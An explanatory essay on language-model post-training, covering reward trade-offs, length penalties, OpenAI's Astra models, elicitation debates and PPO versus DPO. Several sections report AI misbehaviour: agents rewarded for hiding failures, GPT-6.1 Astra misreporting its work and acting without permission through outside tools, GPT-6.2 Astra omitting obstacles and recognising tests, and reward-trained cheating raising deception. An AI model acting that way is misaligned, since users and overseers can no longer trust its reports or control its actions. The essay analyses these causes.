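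| Starting model | Clear and right | Clear and wrong | Cryptic and right | Cryptic and wrong | Clear share before | Clear share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both styles equally accurate | 30% | 45% | 10% | 15% | 75% | 75% |
| Cryptic style more accurate | 20% | 55% | 15% | 10% | 75% | 57% |

In the second case, clear answers become less common even though nobody penalized them. But if explaining each step helps a model avoid mistakes, the same training makes its answers clearer.

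### Several rewards, one set of parameters

A real model uses the same parameters to answer mathematics problems and everything else, so training on one kind of task can change how it handles the other. The ideal solution assumes that a model's answers to mathematics problems can change without affecting its other answers.

Let g_task be the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the task reward fastest, and g_chat the same for a reward for good conversation. If the developer gives the two rewards weights of w_task and w_chat, each training step moves the parameters along w_task·g_task + w_chat·g_chat. For a small step of size η, the chat reward changes by about

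η × (w_chat‖g_chat‖² + w_task(g_task · g_chat))

The first term is never negative. The second is zero if the two directions are perpendicular, and negative if they conflict. Suppose ‖g_chat‖² is 1 and g_task · g_chat is −0.5. With weights of 0.5 on tasks and 0.5 on chat, the chat reward rises by 0.25η. With 0.8 on tasks and 0.2 on chat, it falls by 0.2η, even though the developer still rewards good conversation. The chat reward stays level when tasks have two-thirds of the weight.

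Conversation can also suffer without such a conflict, if a developer devotes little of its limited staff, prompts and testing time to it. This would be easier to fix, because the next release could improve conversation without giving up anything else.

Training can directly reward some bad habits. An agent is a model that carries out a long task with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a job that looks complete and 0.7 for an honest report that one part failed. An agent that hides the failure gets 0 if the grader notices and 1 otherwise. If the grader notices with probability p, hiding the failure scores 1 − p on average, which is higher than the score for honesty whenever p is below 30%. Similarly, if the grader rewards only finished jobs, the agent gets nothing for asking the user's permission.

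### Pressure for short outputs

Every token uses the developer's computing power and the user's money or time, so a developer may subtract a small penalty for length from the reward. Suppose two answers are both right, but one is a full explanation of 400 tokens and the other is a terse one of 100. Each gets 1 for being right. A judge gives the full answer 0.9 for clarity and the terse one 0.6, and the length penalty is 0.03 per 100 tokens.

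| Weight on clarity | Total reward, full explanation | Total reward, terse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 + 0.18 − 0.12 = 1.06 | 1 + 0.12 − 0.03 = 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 1 + 0.36 − 0.12 = 1.24 | 1 + 0.24 − 0.03 = 1.21 |

The gap is only 0.03 either way, but training can magnify it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e³, or about 20.

A length penalty can also train an agent to give up. If success earns 1 point and each token loses c points, an agent that needs n more tokens and has probability p of success earns p − cn on average by continuing and nothing by stopping. At a penalty of 0.1 points per 100,000 tokens, an agent that needs another 300,000 does better to stop if its chance of success is below 30%, even though its user might much prefer it to keep trying.

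Shorter answers are often better, though. Preference data tends to favour long answers, and a length penalty can correct for that. The penalty does harm when it is large compared with any reward for being understood.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI builds its Astra models for long professional tasks. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes the company as saying it trained the model specifically for professional environments. This confirms the purpose of the training, but not that conversation got less attention as a result.

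OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

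This is the expected result of rewarding finished work while rarely detecting false reports. OpenAI has confirmed part of that account. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. However, she was describing a tension between two qualities of the finished model and did not blame any stage of training.

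Zeff's report that GPT-6.1 Astra improved at writing as well as at long tasks fits this view less well. The model's honesty and restraint got worse while its writing improved, which suggests that the training displaced something narrower than "conversation".

OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out seven weeks later, started from the same base model as the earlier model. If it did, any differences between them must come from post-training, and comparing them would be a good test of this view, but the comparison would be much weaker evidence if OpenAI also changed the base model.

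### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls the pair "a new standard for professional work" and promises better results from fewer output tokens.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). It scored 9 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. On both tests, it cost less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra.

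Lower prices explain only part of that saving. OpenAI had cut the price of ordinary input and output by 20%, and the price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed, by 60%. For the same number of tokens, even a job made up entirely of cached input would have cost 40% as much as before, so Astra must also have used fewer tokens. That is consistent with a penalty on length in training, but a more capable model may also need fewer attempts.

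OpenAI also reported that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought this comparison overstated Astra's advantage, because Fable seemed to be running at its most expensive setting for no good reason. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he also cites two outside measures on which the models are closer. The research group Epoch rates them equal, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rates Fable higher at its top setting and equal to Astra at the next one down.

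Many users of the new models were less impressed, and the models' use of fewer tokens did not always save them time. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, Keverenge (2026) describes recurring complaints from early testers that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments before finishing them, and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. One tester spent days having a model improve a coding project, which reportedly ended up performing worse than when he started.

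Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, largely accepted the criticism on launch day. He wrote that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases. Thibault Sottiaux, also of OpenAI, said the company had changed the models substantially in the three or four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed those changes. He still listed creative taste and ease of use as things to improve.

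Late changes can't account for all of the complaints. Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz reported that feedback was still mostly negative. He said the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

Mowshowitz also suggested a cause, saying that Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. He inferred this from the model's behavior, without inside knowledge of its training. Altman confirmed that the models are less pleasant to use than OpenAI would like, and his promise to prioritize this may mean that other goals had come first. But he did not say that training on gradable tasks had caused the problem.

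### What the system card adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports the safety tests OpenAI ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

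This is the best evidence for the displacement view. A user who reads that a job is finished, and later finds that the model hit a problem and didn't report it, has a poor assistant however good the rest of the work is. A grader that relied on the model's reports would also reward it for leaving out such problems. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it had a related fault.

The view explains some of the other complaints much less well:

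| Complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra | Would rewarding finished, checkable work cause it? |
|---|---|
| Leaves known obstacles out of its reports | Yes, if the grader seldom notices |
| Writes summaries that are hard to understand | Quite possibly, if the grader scores the work and ignores the summary |
| Misjudges what the user wants | Quite possibly, if training tasks always state their goals in full |
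| Abandons assignments early | Only if training also penalizes long attempts |
| Gets stuck in loops | Probably not, since a loop uses up tokens and finishes nothing |

The abandoned assignments may instead be a side effect of safety work. OpenAI had just withdrawn a model for pushing ahead without permission. If it then penalized such behaviour, the next model could have learned to stop too soon. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the sequence of events at least as well as a length penalty does.

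### Where Astra did better

Some testers valued what the training had achieved. Keverenge reports praise for Astra's ability to spot problems that other models had missed, find unconventional solutions and build impressive 3D projects. Mowshowitz is critical of the model but considers it highly useful when the user can set up a task so that it doesn't have to guess the intention. Someone who wants a proof or a working simulation may not much mind an awkward summary.

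Astra also behaved better than its rivals on at least one test, GDPx, a benchmark of work tasks that includes an alignment score. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% on alignment, about four times the previous best, Fable 5.2's 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

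GPT-6.1 Astra handled asking for permission badly, so strong performance on professional tasks doesn't rule out restraint. Perhaps OpenAI trained for it directly. A benchmark can score whether an agent asked before acting, so this part of good behaviour is gradable too.

Mowshowitz, who considers Astra rather misaligned, took the GDPx result as a sign that alignment tests are poor. The system card gives this view some support. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. But the GDPx score and the complaints could both be accurate, because asking before acting and writing a clear summary are different skills.

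### Experiments on the trade-off

Outsiders can't retrain Astra with different rewards, so the more direct evidence comes from smaller models, and it is mixed. In experiments on forgetting by Chen and colleagues, training with GRPO only slightly reduced the model's performance on other tasks, which is evidence against the view that training on gradable tasks generally damages other behaviour. But the runs were short and each covered one task, and nobody measured whether the model had become less pleasant to talk to.

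Olmo 3 gives a clearer example of two goals in conflict. Ettinger and colleagues preferred the version trained on chat pairs of similar length, although it did worse at mathematics. If they had chosen by mathematics score alone, they would have released the other version. A developer can therefore sacrifice conversational quality when selecting a model, as well as when training one.

Yang and colleagues found that Olmo 3 also sided with the user's opinion more often after its final reinforcement learning stage. Displacement could explain the rise, but another language model scored the open-ended chat in that stage, and higher scores for agreeing with the user would have the same effect.

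The evidence on deception is more direct. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks made it more deceptive. A grader that an agent can fool rewards cheating even if the developer does not intend it to. The finding therefore makes it more plausible that GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports came from its task training, though OpenAI has not said so.

Developers train reasoning models heavily on gradable problems. These models coped with their own earlier mistakes in the adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues, but did no better than other models when a request arrived in pieces. Gradable training could explain both results. A sum has a definite answer at every turn, so it resembles the problems used in training. But a model that always receives complete problems in training gets no practice at knowing when to ask a question.

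Training a model on a second goal at the same time can prevent some of the damage. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of InstructGPT's lost test scores by adding ordinary pretraining text to its reinforcement learning. For a model like Astra, the equivalent would be to keep rewarding good conversation throughout its training on tasks, much as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.

The results of training on a mixture of gradable tasks and conversation still depend on how well the developer measures the quality of conversation. Programs can check a calculation, but people or another model must judge whether a summary is clear or a reply is considerate. These judges have their own biases, as OpenAI learned when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users.

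## Does post-training add ability or bring out what is there?

The explanations so far all involve faults in post-training. How much they can explain depends on how much post-training can change a model. If it only brings out what a base model can already do, which researchers call elicitation, a small set of good examples should be enough, and the assistant will fail at any request that the base model fails at under every prompt. If post-training adds ability, more data should keep helping, and developers can fix more failures without going back to pretraining.

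### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. To test it, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

LIMA's training set was designed to pair varied prompts with answers in one consistent style. It included 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, 200 that the researchers wrote themselves, and 50 adapted from a collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts.

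| Compared with | LIMA's answer was preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF) | 65% |

People preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time, and the other 43% includes ties. Still, LIMA beat a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF and a copy of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples written by another model. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many examples did not raise the scores that ChatGPT gave its answers. Removing the quality filter on the examples lowered the scores by half a point on a six-point scale.

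None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples went beyond one message and one reply, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live chats. The team added 30 example dialogues, trained again from the base model and repeated the chats from the same opening prompts. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can't teach a model much about the world, so the base model very probably already had the ability to hold a conversation. However, the sample is tiny, and the team graded the replies itself.

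LIMA did worse when users meant harm. Thirteen of its training examples dealt with harmful requests, and it responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts. It told one user which drug would quiet a neighbour's dog. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak answer. A thousand examples may be enough for ordinary requests, but they would not have prepared Bing Chat for users who were trying to provoke it.

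### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further by leaving the base model's parameters unchanged. They first compared Llama 2 with its chat version. The chat model wrote an answer, and for each token the team checked how the base model would have ranked it given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Many of the tokens it ranked lower concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

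These percentages make the difference look smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, about 45 tokens would differ from the base model's top prediction, and one token can determine whether an answer begins with help or with an apology and a refusal. The base model was also given the chat model's preceding text at every step, so the comparison shows that it can continue a good answer, but not that it would have started one.

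The team's prompting method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's request. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored, from 1 to 5, the answers to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
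| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For two of the three models, a good prompt did better than the developer's post-training. In one case the training made an answer worse, as Mistral's chat version denied that Facebook had changed its company name, while the base model prompted with URIAL answered correctly.

The result did not hold up well on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. URIAL matched the official chat version for only two base models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both used by Lin and colleagues. On the second turn it was much worse than the chat versions, perhaps because its three examples contain no follow-up questions. LIMA had the same weakness before its team added dialogues to the training data. Lin and colleagues also said that coding, mathematics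 and agent tasks may still need training.

### Lambert's version of elicitation

One can hold the elicitation view without believing that a thousand examples are enough. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, defended a broader version in 2025 in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, on his site Interconnects. He compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team then spends the season improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the car can improve more in that time than it does from one chassis to the next. Ai2 raised the average score of its OLMoE assistant from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

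On this account, a base model has far more ability than a narrow set of examples can bring out, so better post-training can keep producing large gains for a long time. Lambert therefore rejects the word "superficial". He points out that reinforcement learning on math problems can get a base model to reason at length and can raise its scores on a wide range of reasoning tests, which is much more than a change of format.

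The main objection to the view that post-training brings out existing ability is that it teaches specific skills. For example, models kept improving as they were trained on more of the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct 2, up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert replies that most of that gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems improved models more than millions of written solutions had. He argues that if a few thousand problems are enough to produce the ability, it must already have been there.

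Lambert's account is hard to test. He admits that it is difficult to know when a skill is entirely new, and says it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. Under that assumption, almost any improvement can be described as elicitation.

### Copied style and missing ability

If post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, a weak base model should not become a strong assistant by imitating a strong one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this when many developers believed they could match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

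Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. The team then tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of short questions people had typed into Google.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar short questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

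Training models to imitate ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks made them less accurate, although they looked much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, used a list 83% of the time. When asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best imitation model wrote an introduction, four confident points and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

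These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis but undermine the best evidence for it. The copies learned a format and gained no general knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts. People still liked them, so the votes LIMA won can't show that a thousand examples are enough for anything beyond format. Training on the 6,000 short questions did raise accuracy, but these were not the test questions, so the training probably taught the models to state briefly what they already knew.

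If an assistant writes well but gets facts wrong, training it on more conversations copied from a stronger model is the wrong remedy. Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model helped much more. Copying lowered accuracy, possibly because it trained the model on unfamiliar facts, a harm that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing two ways of fine-tuning Llama 2 and several other models: full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA mainly changed how answers and sentences began, and using 52,000 or 326,000 examples instead of 1,000 brought no significant improvement. Full fine-tuning changed the model more and made its answers less accurate. In the paper's tests,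 LoRA with 1,000 examples beat full fine-tuning with 326,000. When the fully fine-tuned models made something up, the wrong words had often come from training examples on a similar subject.

The team used the same learning rate for both methods. A given rate usually changes a model less under LoRA, so some of the damage may have come from steps that were too large. The team also tested only single replies and warns against applying the result to training for a particular skill.

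### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested skills that have right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

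P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and ten times the data would multiply it by about 1.58. Such a curve can't continue for ever, because accuracy stops at 100%, but the models showed no early plateau of the kind LIMA had led people to expect.

The team then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time, because it rewarded a chatty style and missed the errors.

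After 100 examples, the models had mostly stopped making formatting errors, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the team added more examples. The plateau in the LIMA experiments was therefore probably in style, which was most of what the judges could see.

A defender of elicitation can still say that the extra problems only made an existing ability more reliable. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make that claim measurable. They ask how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the model:

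C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P, with access to θ, that scores at least δ on task T

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of added parameters, and its length in bits measures how much information somebody must supply. On this definition, the hypothesis holds if short programs are enough for many tasks that would be very hard without the model.

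Post-training often brings out abilities the base model already has. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K. With a plain prompt, none of the three base models tested had scored above 29.6%. A much larger program, of about 150 kilobytes, raised the score only to 78.4%, and the researchers could not do substantially better at any size.

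They also compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before and after training. The best program scored 1.1% on GSM8K with an untrained network and 67.6% with the pretrained model. The higher score required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. A user who types a plain question supplies almost no program, so an assistant can be poor to use even though its base model could do the task with the right help.

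Post-training also raised the ceiling. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following instructions. This looks like added ability, but the post-training data of both models included the training examples for these tests. The search for short programs can also miss better ones, so the base model's true ceiling may be higher than measured.

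The results from 2023 still hold in part. In current open models, a little information still changes behaviour a great deal, and a fluent answer is still poor evidence of knowledge. The claim that extra data does nothing has not held up outside style, and Ai2 gave Olmo 3 Instruct more than two million SFT prompts. But the number of different examples may matter less than the size of that dataset suggests. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, when models learn from long written reasoning, repeating a dataset many times can help more than adding new examples. The gains stop once the model predicts nearly every token of the examples correctly. Zhou and colleagues had also repeated their thousand examples, up to 15 times.

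### Whether reinforcement learning finds new answers

Much of the recent argument is about reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. Its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. If training raises the 10% to 80%, the assistant becomes far more useful, but pass@32 hardly changes. A large rise in pass@32 would suggest that the model can now solve problems it could almost never solve before.

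Wang and Chen (2026) review this dispute in *Where RL Breaks*. Several teams have found that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 without raising pass@k, which suggests that it only sharpens what the base model already does. Others argue that this apparent ceiling is partly a measurement error, or that longer training and a planned sequence of problems can raise it. Work on both sides finds that reinforcement learning builds new strategies only from skills the base model already has. When Wang and Chen trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its pass@1 on a set of competition problems rose greatly, but its pass@32 fell slightly, from 91.2% to 90.6%.

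The choice of algorithm does not by itself determine whether post-training adds ability or brings out what is there. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, if the demonstrations are good enough. It also argues that reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only amplify behaviour the model already had, as in the exact solution to the RLHF objective.

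The sharpening view is fairly encouraging for chat, because a base model avoids most failures of tone, repetition or relevance in at least some of its attempts. Post-training should be able to make those good attempts the norm. A fact the model doesn't know is different, because no number of attempts will reliably produce it.

### When longer pretraining makes a model harder to tune

A base model can also have the less obvious fault of being easy to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B that Ai2 had saved at different points in pretraining. They used Anthropic's HH data and chose the best learning rate for each copy.

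The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but the assistants made from it did not. The assistant made after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, than the one made after 2.3 trillion. Its scores were roughly level with those of an assistant made after only 1.5 trillion. "Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" calls this catastrophic overtraining.

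To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise to the parameters after training. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained longer. Early in pretraining, a model improves faster than it becomes fragile. Later, the fragility grows faster, so more pretraining leaves the model worse after any change of that size. Fine-tuning did the same kind of damage.

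They also proved a version of this for a simple linear network that learns patterns one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σ be the strength of the next pattern, d the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise. Learning that pattern changes the error after noise by at least

2dγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the extra damage from noise and the second is the improvement from knowing the pattern. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a pattern of strength 2 causes damage of 1 and an improvement of 4. A pattern of strength 0.2 causes damage of 0.1 and an improvement of only 0.04, so the network would have performed better if training had stopped before it learned that pattern.

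In the real models, the problem began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. It did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 per parameter. These experiments don't establish that the ratio of tokens to parameters is what matters, but if it is, small models with very long pretraining are the most at risk.

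*EvoLM* (2025) describes a similar stall in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and finds that it limits reinforcement learning as well as SFT. It also reports that when pretraining is short, a smaller model can beat a larger one after the same post-training.

Later work attributes much of a model's fragility under fine-tuning to how pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which lets the model settle where even a small change in its parameters raises the loss steeply. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to this sensitivity. They fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters each at different learning rates and compared them once they fitted the examples equally well. The models fine-tuned at lower learning rates had kept more of their general ability. *Pre-training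 LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes not lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining.

A developer with a fragile base model can still limit the damage from tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less harm when training moves gradually from pretraining text to example conversations, or keeps mixing in some pretraining text. Smaller weight updates also help, although Springer and colleagues found that they can leave the model worse at the new task. The damage therefore depends on both the base model and how the developer tunes it.

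An effect of 2% or 3% is too small to explain why an assistant threatens people. These experiments measured knowledge and helpfulness, not hostility, so they also don't support Hubinger's suggestion that larger base models make such behaviour harder to remove. A better base model is usually still the better choice. In tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, the models that started ahead on a task stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning data.

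### Repairing the base model

A developer can supply what a base model lacks. Wang and Chen study a model's failures to find what is missing. They train the model with reinforcement learning, collect its attempts at the training problems, and rank short phrases by how often the attempts containing them succeed.

A few phrases marked failure very reliably. When OLMo2-1B wrote "Let's recheck" while working on a GSM8K problem, it reached the right answer only 5.6% of the time. The phrase is a symptom of failure, not a cause. It was common in the model's later training data, where each of the GSM8K phrases searched for typically appeared in tens of thousands of documents, but the model had not learned what to do after writing it. Stronger models failed at particular operations instead. Qwen3-4B, for example, never got the right answer when it wrote "the inverse of A".

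Reinforcement learning didn't remove these weak spots. Over 210 steps, OLMo2-1B's accuracy on its training problems rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of attempts that contained a failure phrase stayed between 5% and 7%. The algorithm learns how to continue from such a phrase only by sampling continuations that succeed, and few did. Yet for 46% of the affected problems, another of the model's five attempts was correct, so the model could often solve the problem.

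For the repair, Wang and Chen searched for the phrases and retrieved 35 million tokens of pretraining text containing them. They trained the base model on that text, then ran the same reinforcement learning again. As a control, they used the same amount of text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

| Model and test | No extra text | Control text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K, early insertion | 37.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
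| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.5 | 73.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed tasks | 72.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| OLMo2-1B, mixed tasks | 52.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 |

(Scores are percentages after reinforcement learning. "Early insertion" means before the last part of pretraining, which Wang and Chen cut short in those runs.)

The model scored higher with the targeted text than with the control in 10 of 11 comparisons on GSM8K and the mixed tasks, but the gains were small. Repeated runs of the same set-up differed by about a point, and most of the figures come from a single run. In the last row, the model did best with no extra text. Using more text did not help either. With a billion retrieved tokens, Qwen3-4B's average on eight mathematics and science tests fell from 37.5 to 18.8 before any reinforcement learning.

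The repair worked much better for missing skills than for bad habits. Afterwards, 49.9% of Qwen3-4B's attempts containing "the inverse of A" succeeded. OLMo2-1B wrote "Let's recheck" nearly four times as often as before, but still only 6.3% of the attempts containing it succeeded. A model can learn how to invert a matrix from text about matrices, but text in which somebody rechecks their own work doesn't contain the mistake the model has just made.

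Wang and Chen tested mathematics, science and general knowledge, not conversation. In a chat, the nearest equivalent to what they studied is an assistant that apologises for a mistake and then repeats it. Their results suggest that training the assistant on more text containing apologies would mostly make it apologise more often.

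## Experiments that separate the candidate causes

An assistant that apologises and then repeats its mistake may have been trained on the wrong examples, with a weak method or in an unlucky run, and its transcripts can look the same in each case. Researchers separate these causes by holding the base model fixed, changing one part of post-training and measuring the effect. These experiments are also the best evidence on whether the data or the algorithm matters more.

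### PPO against DPO

The most direct test of the algorithm gives PPO and DPO the same starting model and the same comparisons. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 2 7B and the HH-RLHF comparisons. It also tested repeated DPO, which trains on fresh answers compared by a reward model. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the SFT model at 0.532, DPO at 0.611, repeated DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Fresh answers therefore closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO without any change to the loss function. When GPT-4 compared answers directly, it preferred PPO's to ordinary DPO's by 42% to 30%, and to repeated DPO's by 36% to 28%; the rest were ties.

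A second experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. If both answers were safe, the team preferred the more helpful one. Otherwise, it preferred the safer one.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
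| The same, without pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of repeated DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

(Helpfulness is relative to an existing model trained for the same purpose.)

The results suggest that better data cannot replace a better algorithm. Once the team had cleaned the data, DPO was almost as safe as PPO, but the safest DPO models were slightly less helpful than the model they started from. PPO produced a model that was both safe and helpful.

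PPO's advantage was largest in programming, where tests of the code gave nearly perfect feedback. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of one set of competition problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless snippets. On the easiest problems of another set, PPO beat SFT by 5.8 points at 34 billion parameters and 2.7 at 13 billion, but trailed it by 0.6 at 7 billion.

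These gains depended on careful tuning. With small batches of 64 examples, PPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on the easiest problems from 38.6% after SFT to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. In dialogue, the same changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the untuned version beat DPO.

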